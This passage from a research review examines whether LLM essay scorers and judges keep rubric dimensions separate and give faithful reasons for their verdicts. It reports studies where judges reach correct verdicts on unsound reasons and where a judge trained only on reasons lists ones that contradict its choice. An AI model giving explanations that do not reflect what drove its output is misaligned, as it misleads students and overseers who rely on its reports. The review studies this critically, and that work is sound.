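The models' own scores were much less accurate than the probes' predictions. Their median correlation with the human scores was 0.41 across all 75 responses, whereas an $R^2$ of 0.773 corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.9. The comparison is loose because only the probes learned from human scores. Still, the models' internal representations seem to contain information about quality that their scores don't fully reflect. The probes also usually became less accurate in later layers, with $R^2$ falling by a median of 34% between the best layer and the last.

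These probes predicted overall scores, so they can't show whether a model separates the dimensions. To test that, Huang and colleagues used the 104 damaged essays described earlier. Llama 3.3 70B produced these by rewriting 26 highly rated responses, once for each of the four dimensions that apply to the task. The three tasks cover six dimensions in total: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, task relevance, and argument relevance. Each contrastive direction is based on only 5, 9 or 12 pairs of essays, depending on the task.

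The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for partly opposite ones. If a model represents grammar separately, its grammar direction for emails should be closer to its grammar direction for essays than to its vocabulary direction for emails. On average, a direction's similarity to the same dimension in other tasks exceeded its similarity to other dimensions in the same task by 0.372 for emails and 0.609 for essays. For short answers the difference was −0.220, so the dimensions were not separate there.

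Similarity varied widely between pairs of dimensions. After a correction for noise, grammar had a similarity of −0.10 with argument relevance, 0.49 with vocabulary and 1.00 with spelling and punctuation. The 1.00 comes only from short answers and may reflect edits that changed more than intended, such as the spelling edit that also removed capital letters.

### Steering with matching and mismatched directions

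Huang and colleagues then steered the models while they scored the damaged essays, using the direction for either the damaged quality (matching) or a different one (mismatched). The researchers measured how much this changed the model's expected overall score, on a scale with a maximum of 5 or 6.

Matching directions raised the score by an average of 0.168 to 0.359 points for five of the six dimensions, while the direction for argument relevance had no detectable effect. But over 74,304 paired comparisons, matching directions raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than mismatched directions did (95% confidence interval 0.0036 to 0.0117), which is 1.74% of the average size of the matching directions' effect. The researchers' threshold for a practically meaningful advantage was 0.05 points or 10% of the effect.

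Only four dimensions both moved the score and had reliably measured directions: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, and spelling and punctuation. The matching direction had no detectable advantage in any of the ten head-to-head comparisons these dimensions allowed. In one, the spelling and punctuation direction raised the scores of vocabulary-damaged essays more than the vocabulary direction did. However, the individual comparisons are imprecise. The confidence interval for grammar against vocabulary runs from −0.018 to 0.112 points, so a meaningful advantage is still possible.

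Two directions can be different and still have the same effect on the score. Suppose the activations have three components, and the model represents grammar along the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and vocabulary along (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosine similarity of these directions is 0.64, so a researcher can tell them apart. But if the score depends only on the first component, steering equally far in either direction raises it by the same amount.

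### Three checks for noise and overlap

Noisy or overlapping directions could hide a real advantage for the matching direction. To measure each direction's reliability, the researchers split the essay pairs used to calculate it in half, calculated a direction from each half and compared the two. The matching advantage did not rise steadily with reliability. It was 5.4% of the effect for directions with a reliability of at least 0.6, 3.1% for those with at least 0.7, and 8.3% for the most reliable quarter.

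In the most reliable quarter, matching directions raised the score by 0.670 points and mismatched ones by 0.605. The confidence interval for the 0.065-point difference, 0.057 to 0.072, is entirely above the researchers' threshold of 0.05 points, although 8.3% is below their alternative threshold of 10%. Huang and colleagues reasonably call this advantage modest, but it also means the pooled figure of 1.74% probably understates how selective the models are.

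The second check removed the component shared by all the dimensions in a task. The remaining parts of the directions lowered the score by 0.093 points when matched and 0.100 when mismatched, about as much as a random push (0.101). Most of the original increase therefore came from the shared component.

The third check removed only the overlap between the two directions in each comparison. Compared with a random push, what remained of the matching direction raised the score by 0.194 points, and what remained of the mismatched direction raised it by 0.181. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero (−0.015 to 0.042). Each direction still had some influence without the overlap, but matching the direction to the damage made no clear difference. The check excluded pairs that were too similar to separate, where overlap matters most.

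Weak scoring doesn't seem to explain the result. In the seven models whose scores correlated with human scores at 0.6 or more, the matching advantage was 1.9% of the effect. The researchers chose this cut-off after seeing the correlations, so they treat the comparison as exploratory.

### Why equal effects do not prove shared control

Huang and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are different ways of adjusting one shared mechanism. But they measured only the overall score, and a scorer with completely separate dimensions could give the same results.

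Suppose a scorer averages its internal values for grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, and an essay with damaged grammar has values of 2, 5 and 5, for an overall score of 4. Raising either grammar or vocabulary by one point increases the overall score to 4.33. Steering along the matching direction, grammar, raises the score more only if vocabulary can't go above 5. The original responses were highly rated, which leaves little room on the rubric's scale, but the activations may not have the same upper limit.

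Removing the common component doesn't settle the question either. In this scorer, the common component could be a push on all three dimensions. Without it, a one-point push on grammar becomes an increase of 2/3 in grammar and a decrease of 1/3 in each of the other two. These changes average to zero, so the overall score stays the same even though the dimensions are separate.

A more direct test would be to have the model rate every dimension and measure whether steering along one dimension's direction changes that dimension's rating more than the others. The current results show only that the directions are nearly interchangeable for raising the overall score.

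### Two readings of shared control

If the control is shared, Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may be merging dimensions that the test treats as separate, or it may be reproducing the structure of human ratings, in which dimensions tend to rise and fall together. They can't tell which is right because their 75 responses have no human dimension scores. With such scores, they could check whether the dimensions that people rate most alike also have the most similar directions.

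Under the second reading, the model would be imitating human raters accurately, but its dimension scores would still be poor explanations.

The overlap may also come partly from the method. The same LLM produced all the damaged essays, and the directions within a task share original essays. Each direction therefore includes whatever the LLM's rewrites had in common, even if the scorer represents the dimensions separately.

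The study also left out the kinds of models people mostly use as scorers, which are usually instruction-tuned or fine-tuned and often much larger. It used one test and one grading prompt, and steered one layer at a time.

### Errors traced through two trained judges

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) studied two models fine-tuned for evaluation, Themis (8 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus. GPT-4o inserted one error into each of a set of news summaries. Four types of error affected readability (prepositions, tense, spelling and word or sentence order), and four affected adequacy (names, numbers, pronoun references and negation).

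To find where an error influences the rating, the researchers ran the judge on the damaged summary but replaced its activations at one location with those from the original summary. The effect is the share of the change in output that this reverses:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

$X$ is a measure of the judge's output, such as its expected rating. If the original summary gets 4, the damaged summary gets 3, and the replacement raises the rating to 3.5, the effect is 0.5.

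In both judges, the first few of the 32 layers registered all eight types of error at the changed word. The effects of attention, which moves information between words, then spread to the next two or three words for preposition errors but stayed at the changed word for errors in names and numbers. For every type, information about the error then reached the end of the prompt mainly through a band of middle layers, and the rating formed around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

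Vasava and Jiang interpret the early differences as separate strategies for readability and adequacy, but the differences seem to depend more on the type of error than on the dimension. Tense and reordering errors showed the same weak pattern as pronoun and negation errors.

This evidence is consistent with shared control, which would appear as different early processing followed by a common late route. But a common route could also carry separate information about each dimension. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because each summary received a single rating and the researchers did not compare matching and mismatched directions. They also analysed only pairs in which the error changed the rating, which for one method left roughly 25–40% of the readability pairs and 50–70% of the adequacy pairs.

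The study suggests that findings from base models may apply only partly to fine-tuned ones. Llama-3-8B, the base model for Themis, had the same middle-layer route, but its rating formed two layers later than in Themis, and its early layers contributed to the rating more directly. Fine-tuning therefore changed how the model formed its rating, but nobody has tested whether it also makes the dimensions more separate.

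### One direction across different judgments

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing for a shared control in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They examined five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five rating tasks: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), how similar two sentences are, how helpful a response is and how positive a review is. For each task, they traced the internal connections that most affected the rating. In Gemma-3-12B, any two tasks shared about half or more of the components involved.

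They then took the difference in activations between high-rated and low-rated sentences on the grammar task and added it to the model's activations while it rated entailment. In four of the five models, the average entailment rating started between 2.75 and 3.36 and rose to at least 4.94 out of 5. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 3.27 to 4.21. In a control experiment on Gemma-3-12B, adding random directions of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs, so the increase was not a general result of disturbing the model.

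The finding that a grammar direction raises entailment ratings fits well with shared control and extends the evidence to larger, instruction-tuned models. But the grammar and entailment ratings involved different questions about different texts, and a model could use one general signal across tasks while still separating the dimensions of a single essay.

The grammar direction may also partly represent a tendency to output high numbers. Feldhus and colleagues found that a direction derived from yes-or-no similarity judgments did not reliably raise similarity ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, and in Qwen2.5-7B the average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08. They attribute this to separate components that convert a judgment into the requested format. One would also expect this result if the grammar direction worked partly by favouring the number 5.

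The strong steering also makes selectivity hard to detect in these results. Average ratings were already 4.94 or more, so a direction taken from the entailment task itself could hardly have raised them further, and even a large advantage for the matching direction would not show up.

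## Asking models to report weights that are known

Anyone can ask a model how much each dimension counted, whereas probing and steering require access to the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for explaining AI models, calls this accessibility the main practical advantage of self-reports.

A scoring model's report of its own weights is hard to check when the true weights are unknown. If a model reports that grammar has a weight of 0.5, a researcher can compare this only with an estimate, such as a weight fitted to the model's scores, and if the two differ, either could be wrong. Even a match may not show that the model can report its own weights, because it could grade roughly as people do and also guess from common sense that graders care about grammar. Researchers can avoid both problems by installing randomly chosen weights in the model,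 since these are known and can't be guessed from common sense.

### Installing random weights

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpretability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report known weights. They first fine-tuned the models to choose between two options in 100 settings, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each setting had five attributes with random weights. For example, floor area might count 2.3 times as much as natural light.

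A follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), gives a formula for the value of an option $x$:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, from −100 to 100, and the fraction is the option's position between the lowest and highest possible values of that attribute. Suppose that size has a weight of 100, noise has a weight of −50, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo at 0.5 for size and 0.2 for noise scores 50 − 10 = 40. Another at 0.8 for size and 0.9 for noise scores 80 − 45 = 35, so the first is the correct choice. The training examples contain the options and the correct choice but not the weights.

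The researchers then used logistic regression on the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. A model may learn the installed weights imperfectly, for instance if it already favours larger condos. An accurate report should match the weights the model actually uses, even if they differ from the installed ones.

Finally, they asked for the weights in a new conversation, so the models couldn't work them out from their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the learned ones. As a rough guide, if the weights were normally distributed, the reported weights would put two attributes in the right order about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing.

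### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on examples of accurate reports from half of the settings. In the other half, the correlation rose to about 0.75, which corresponds to getting the order right about 77% of the time.

The training also improved reports of weights that nobody had installed. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new characters, using the preferences they already associated with that character. The correlation between these native weights and the reported weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

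This result is the most relevant to rubric scorers, whose weights usually come from ordinary training. It is also harder to interpret, because native weights aren't random and a model could guess many of them. Atkinson and colleagues found that most of their models gave better-than-chance reports before any training on preferences, and suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. Training on accurate reports may therefore have taught GPT-4o to express common sense more precisely in numbers.

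One test of a model's self-reports is whether a second model can describe it equally well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. In another, models' stated judgments about language matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

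### Results from open models

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between installed and learned weights. But their reports became less accurate during training, and only the largest model began to recover its initial accuracy. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models ended up negatively correlated with their learned weights, and the researchers can't explain why.

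A version of the 32-billion-parameter model with adjusted training settings did much better, but only after a delay. At an early checkpoint, its learned weights correlated at 0.82 with the installed ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the learned weights. By a later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore apply its weights accurately long before it can report them accurately. In Gemma-4, another family of open models, only the 31-billion-parameter model reported its weights accurately, and it did so without this delay.

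The 0.83 warrants some caution because the researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and picked the best partly by how accurate the model's reports were. Plunkett is an author of both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

### Whether the weights cause the reports

An accurate report may not depend on the weights it describes. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out that fine-tuning could separately cause a model to choose by certain weights and to store a description of them. The report would then be accurate because both came from the same training. They compare this to someone who has read that people generally use a mental shortcut and so correctly guesses that they are using it too.

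Changing the weights would show whether a scorer reports its current weights or a stored description of them. Suppose a scorer has learned to give grammar a weight of 0.6 and has also stored that figure. If a new prompt lowers the real weight to 0.3, a scorer that reads its current weights will report 0.3, but one that relies on the stored figure will still report 0.6. Morris and Plunkett expect stored descriptions to fail in unfamiliar situations for this reason.

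Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models for a shared cause of their choices and reports. They built 32 pairs of models that all chose well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For every model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.16 to 0.36).

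The models that report their weights accurately thus seem to share more components between the two tasks, as they would if the weights caused the reports. But the two groups overlap in similarity, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. A model with low similarity might still report its weights accurately through an unrelated mechanism.

### When the order is right and the sizes are wrong

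Suppose researchers install weights of 0.6 for grammar, 0.3 for organisation and 0.1 for evidence, and the scorer reports 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The correlation between the installed and reported weights is 0.92, higher than any of the model results above. The table shows what happens when someone relies on the reported weights.

| Use of the weights | Installed weights | Reported weights |
|---|---|---|
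| Find the dimension that counts most | Grammar | Grammar |
| Predict the gain from raising grammar by 2 points | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Choose between 1 more point for grammar and 1.5 more for organisation | Grammar (0.6 against 0.45) | Organisation (0.6 against 0.5) |
| Find what cost most in an essay scoring 2, 4 and 4 out of 5 | Grammar (1.8 points lost) | Grammar (1.5 points lost) |
| Find what cost most in an essay scoring 3, 2 and 5 out of 5 | Grammar (1.2 against 0.9) | Organisation (1.2 against 1.0) |

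A student who can raise one dimension by one point should choose grammar under either set of weights, so the error does not change the general advice. The report also gives the right reason for the first essay, because grammar is by far that essay's weakest dimension.

It gives the wrong reason for the second essay, where organisation has the lowest score but grammar lowered the overall score more. The error changes the answer whenever the shortfall in organisation is between 1.25 and 2 times the shortfall in grammar. Forecasts of how much a score would rise are also wrong, as are trade-offs in the same range.

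Recalculating overall scores from the reported weights would hardly reveal the problem. If the three dimensions vary equally and independently, totals from the two sets of weights correlate at 0.98. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, note that almost any weights give similar totals when the dimensions are uncorrelated or positively correlated, as essay dimensions usually are.

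They also warn against comparing sets of weights by their correlation. Weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, although the first set puts nearly all the weight on one dimension and the second splits it almost equally. A study of stated weights should therefore report the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

### How well people report their own weights

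Psychologists have long compared the weights people say they use with weights fitted to their judgments. In an early example of such fitting, *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) modelled how two stockbrokers used 11 factors to rate stocks' growth potential. For both brokers, the effect of some factors depended substantially on others, so a single list of weights could not fully describe their judgments.

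In an influential 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that stated and fitted weights often differ substantially. John and Edwards reviewed the evidence in 1978 and rejected this conclusion, citing many newer studies in which the two agreed well.

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued more broadly that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices and that their explanations are mostly inferences made afterwards. In their experiments, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

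Later research suggests that people have partial insight into their own weights. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that weights obtained in different ways, such as by asking people and by analysing their choices, typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70.

Some recent results are higher. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes each, then report how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

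Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated people's insight by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes. Only 40% of their participants did so, while the rest used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute. Observers who were shown a participant's choices were less accurate about that participant's decision process than the participant was, which suggests that people don't just infer their weights from their choices. However, participants' reports of which shortcuts they had used were only weakly related to the shortcuts that best fitted their choices.

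GPT-4o's initial correlation of about 0.5 is therefore within the usual human range, and its correlation after training is close to the better human results. The comparison is rough, because people reported their weights after making 100 choices that they could remember, while the models had no record of their choices.

### Why accurate weights don't explain a single score

*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with their own descriptions, distinguishes descriptions of general properties from counterfactual explanations, which compare particular cases. For example, "Grammar has a weight of 0.6" describes a general property, while "Grammar held this score down" is a counterfactual explanation because it implies that this essay would have scored higher with better grammar. The experiments with installed weights test only descriptions of general properties.

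Atkinson and colleagues asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute in a particular decision, but they averaged 24 of these reports for each character and compared the average with one set of weights fitted to 16 choices. Averaging can cancel errors in individual reports, but a student usually sees only one explanation.

A model choosing between condos also receives the attributes as numbers, such as 458 square feet. An essay scorer has to produce its own ratings first, and accurately reported weights don't show whether those ratings reflect the essay's separate qualities or a general impression.

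Installed weights also stay the same for every choice in a setting. If an LLM judge changes its weights from one text to the next, as Feuer and colleagues' prompt encouraged judges to do, a report of its weights that is correct on average could be wrong for every text.

A closer test would install random dimension weights in an essay scorer and ask it, after each essay, on which dimension the essay had lost the most points. If the scorer also rated each dimension, researchers could calculate the right answer for every essay, as in the table above, and count how often the scorer gave it.

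## Agreement with human reasons

Ordinary scorers have no installed weights to check their reports against, so researchers often compare their reasons with the reasons people give. The comparison measures how plausible the reasons are and can expose careless scoring, but it can't show what caused the score.

### Rating the explanation

The simplest method is to have people rate explanations. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) collected about 26,000 explanations from people and six LLMs for four tasks, including essay scoring. Its rubric for explanations covers eight qualities, including grammaticality, conciseness, coherence and plausibility. Two people and an LLM rated 920 of the explanations, and the LLM alone rated another 4,140. The LLMs' weak explanations usually failed on conciseness and rarely on word choice or cohesion.

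Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left fidelity, a near-synonym of faithfulness, out of their rubric because it concerns the internal workings of AI models and they wanted the rubric to apply to explanations of any kind.

Other researchers compare a model's reasons with those of experts, or have an auditor check that a critique supports its verdict. None of these methods changes the text, the rubric or the scorer's reasoning. Two judges that give the same reasons will therefore get the same result, even if one based its verdict on those reasons and the other based it on length.

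### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched reasons in the most detail. The study started with 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses for which human experts had stated and explained a preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into atomic reasons (separate, concrete points such as "Response A exceeds 100 characters") and dropped vague remarks and duplicates. This left 3 to 7 reasons per pair, with an average of 4.37.

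The judge under test lists its five most important reasons and then picks a response. Another LLM compares the two lists and gives each human reason $i$ a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1 for how well the judge's reason $j$ covers it. Each of the judge's reasons can count for only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't match several. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

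$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}}{|R_h^{(n)}|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching and $|R_h^{(n)}|$ is the number of human reasons for pair $n$.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that response A never named the product and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them, because it praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of either response.

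Among 19 models, o3-mini had about the same accuracy as o3 but almost 50% lower rationale consistency. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts would agree, and a judge limited to five reasons can't score above 0.71 on a pair with seven. But the ranking of models seems fairly robust. Replacing the LLM that compared the lists of reasons barely changed the scores ($R^2$ = 0.983), and the ranking was similar on creative writing, with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

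Wang and colleagues call a correct choice with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term more often used for a model that hides its goals during training. Their results show that o3-mini's stated reasons were poor, but not that it was deceptive. It may have reached the correct choice by luck, or it may have chosen well but explained the choice badly.

### Right preferences with unsound reasons

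In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in generative reward models, which write out reasons before stating a preference. They call a correct preference with unsound reasons "spurious correctness". The rate of spurious correctness is the share of a model's correct preferences whose reasons missed the decisive points in a reference explanation, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives this rate on three benchmarks, with accuracy on the first for comparison.

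| Model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The accuracies are within about four points of each other, but the spurious rates on HelpSteer3 range from 5.6% to 59.0%.

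Only the HelpSteer3 references come from human reasons, which Gemini 3 Pro merged into one explanation per pair. For the other two benchmarks, Gemini saw which response people had preferred and wrote a rationalisation for it. It was instructed to fall back on tone or formatting if the responses had no important differences. Gemini's own very low rates are unsurprising, because it both wrote the references and checked the answers. Its checks agreed well with human ones on a sample of 53 HelpSteer3 cases (F1 score 0.90), but this doesn't validate the references.

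A judge can also have a good reason that the reference omits. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem because strong models rarely disagree with the references. That agreement may partly reflect habits that strong LLMs share.

Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as reward models to train copies of the same chatbot. Rewards rose in both runs, but the chatbot trained with RRM-32B became much worse on outside tests while the other kept improving. Across the reward models in the study, the trained chatbot's performance correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs for which the reward model gave both a correct preference and sound reasons, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These correlations cover only a few reward models, so one chatbot's collapse can heavily influence them. Still, developers choosing a reward model would benefit from checking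 its reasons as well as its accuracy.

### Whether a critique supports its verdict

An auditor can check an explanation without comparing it to human reasons. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges decide whether medical and scientific answers met each criterion in a rubric and write a short critique. GPT-OSS-120B then received the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict. The critique had to cover every part of the criterion to support a verdict of "met", but one missing or contradicted part was enough to support "not met". Critique–verdict consistency is the share of judgments that pass this check.

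Consistency was higher in seven of eight settings when the judge gave its verdict before its critique, even though a critique is least likely to have influenced the verdict in that order. A likely reason is that a judge that has already output "not met" only needs to find some fault to cite.

The verdict-first order also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings and the best-trained models in 12 of 16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with a weaker judge, an inaccurate critique can mislead the verdict that follows. If so, those critiques did influence the verdicts, but made them less accurate. At least with small judges, developers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate verdict and a critique that helped to produce the verdict.

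Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness can all come apart. Suppose a judge gives an essay 2 out of 5 for evidence because the essay is short:

- "The essay cites no sources" supports the score, and a teacher would accept it if it is true, but it isn't why the judge gave a 2.
- "The essay is under 300 words" is the actual cause, but a teacher would reject it as a reason for a low evidence score.
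- "The essay cites three relevant studies" contradicts the score, so it fails the auditor's check before anyone asks about causes.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that fill in an intermediate structure before deciding. A decision can agree with that structure even if the model bypassed it and decided directly from the input, so the paper also tests whether editing the structure changes the decision accordingly.

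### Training on human reasons

Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues both went on to train judges to give better reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the correct preference and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher if the judge recovers more of the human reasons and lists them early:

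$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|} \sum_{k} P@k \times \mathbb{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches}]$$

where $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. If the experts gave two reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match them, the rationale reward is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If its second and third match instead, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. With the wrong preference, the total is zero in both cases.

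Lai and colleagues used a simpler rule that gives a reward of 1 if the preference is correct and the checker accepts the reasons, and 0 otherwise. Both teams compared their method with training on correct preferences alone.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on preferences only | Trained on preferences and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
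| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

Training on preferences alone made the reasons worse in both studies. In the first study, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding the rationale reward cut this share to 0.05%.

These judges may have learned to use human reasons, or only to recite them while choosing on other grounds.

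Training the judges on reasons also changed their choices, which supports the view that they use those reasons rather than just recite them. On two benchmarks of preference accuracy, Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9% with the combined reward and 76.8% with preferences alone. In Lai and colleagues' study, chatbots trained with the new judges averaged about two points higher on eight tests than chatbots trained with the preference-only judges. The chatbots' rewards depended on the judge's preferences and a length limit, not on its reasons, so better recitation alone couldn't have improved the chatbots. Training on reasons must have changed how the judges chose.

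But a judge's choices can improve even if they don't depend on the reasons it gives. Learning to name a missing product or a wrong calculation could improve the model's general ability to assess quality, which could then determine its preference directly, without any effect from the listed reasons. The new judges also learned from information that the preference-only judges never received, and this alone could explain their better choices.

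*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* briefly reports that when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge's preferences stopped agreeing with the reasons it had just listed. This shows that recitation is a real possibility. The combined reward discourages such open contradictions, but it doesn't penalise a judge that picks the longer response and then lists the experts' objections to the shorter one, if the longer response is better. The small gain on creative writing, from 0.239 to 0.253, suggests that some of what the judge learned was specific to the kind of reasons in its training data.

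To separate use from recitation, a tester could keep both responses fixed, replace the judge's list with equally specific reasons that favour the other response, and let the judge continue to its preference. Rewording the original list gives the noise floor:

$$D = P(\text{preference changes} \mid \text{reasons reversed}) - P(\text{preference changes} \mid \text{reasons reworded})$$

If $D$ is 0.2 for the preference-only judge and 0.6 for the judge trained on reasons, the training made the judge depend more on its reasons. If $D$ is 0.2 for both, the training improved the reasons without increasing the judge's dependence on them. A high $D$ could also come from a judge that relies on whatever is in its list, so the tester should repair the flaws in the responses too. In the Tips example, that means adding the product's name to response A and shortening its advertisements. If the judge's preference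 for B was based on those flaws, its confidence in B should then fall.

Neither training paper reports such a test. The nearest result comes from law, in *JPO* (2026), which trains a model to predict criminal judgments. Its training explanations came from a teacher model that could see the actual judgment and, in early experiments, reasoned backwards from it. The researchers restricted the teacher to forward reasoning, then edited the facts of 500 cases to test the trained model. Its cited article, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction in 83% of cases, compared with 61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 43% before fine-tuning. This shows that the predictions depend on the facts of a case, but not that the model reaches them through its written reasoning.

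Developers can also directly reward a model for depending on its reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model that decides whether to intervene receives a reward of 1 for a correct decision, or 1.3 if the correct decision also differs from the one it would have made with its reasoning cut short. The model's reasons don't have to match a human's. The model could learn to postpone its decision until the end whatever the reasoning contained, so the researchers also test it with neutral filler in place of the reasoning.

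### Plausible explanations and wrong scores

The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters in practice partly because, as user studies suggest, people often can't tell when a plausible explanation accompanies a wrong score. In work by Kim and others (not the reversed-scale experiments described earlier), LLM explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises this result and adds that sources people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites similar findings and notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking the logic closely.

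*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports in its literature review that when people saw responses one at a time, they rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. A high plausibility rating could therefore make an unfaithful explanation more harmful, because it gives the reader less reason to question the score.

These studies mostly concern answers to questions and advice on decisions, so the size of the effect for essay grades is unknown. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students were happy to use an automated grader for practice but wanted a person to verify real grades, perhaps because staff on their course already did this for exams. That person would need to reread the essay, since someone who checked only the explanation could easily approve a wrong grade.

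## Scorers whose dimensions determine the score by design

Someone who reads only a scorer's explanation can't tell whether the dimension scores produced the overall score. Developers can remove this doubt by building the scorer so that nothing else could have produced it. The scorer rates each dimension separately, and a formula calculates the overall score from those ratings alone:

$$s_j = f_j(x, R_j), \qquad y = g(s_1, \ldots, s_k)$$

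Here $f_j$ is the model that rates dimension $j$ of text $x$, $R_j$ is the part of the rubric for that dimension, and $g$ is the formula. Developers can fix $g$ in advance, as in Gunjal and colleagues' explicit aggregation, or learn it from data, as Cao and colleagues did by fitting new weights to judges' attribute comparisons.

### What the formula guarantees

In this design, the text can affect the overall score only through the dimension scores, so two essays with the same dimension scores get the same overall score, whatever their length or author. As with the sample report, a reader can check a comment such as "grammar held the score down" with arithmetic alone.

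Readers still need the exact formula. Rao and Callison-Burch's software makes a separate model call for each criterion. If the rubric has at least one positive weight, it then computes

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{W_+}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the text meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, $W_+$ is the sum of the positive weights, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the positive weights add up to 4, and a response earns 1 point but has two faults with a weight of −1 each. The sum is −1, so the score is 0. Correcting either fault alone leaves the score at 0, while correcting both raises it to 0.25. Even with a known formula, changing one dimension at a time can therefore miss a cause.

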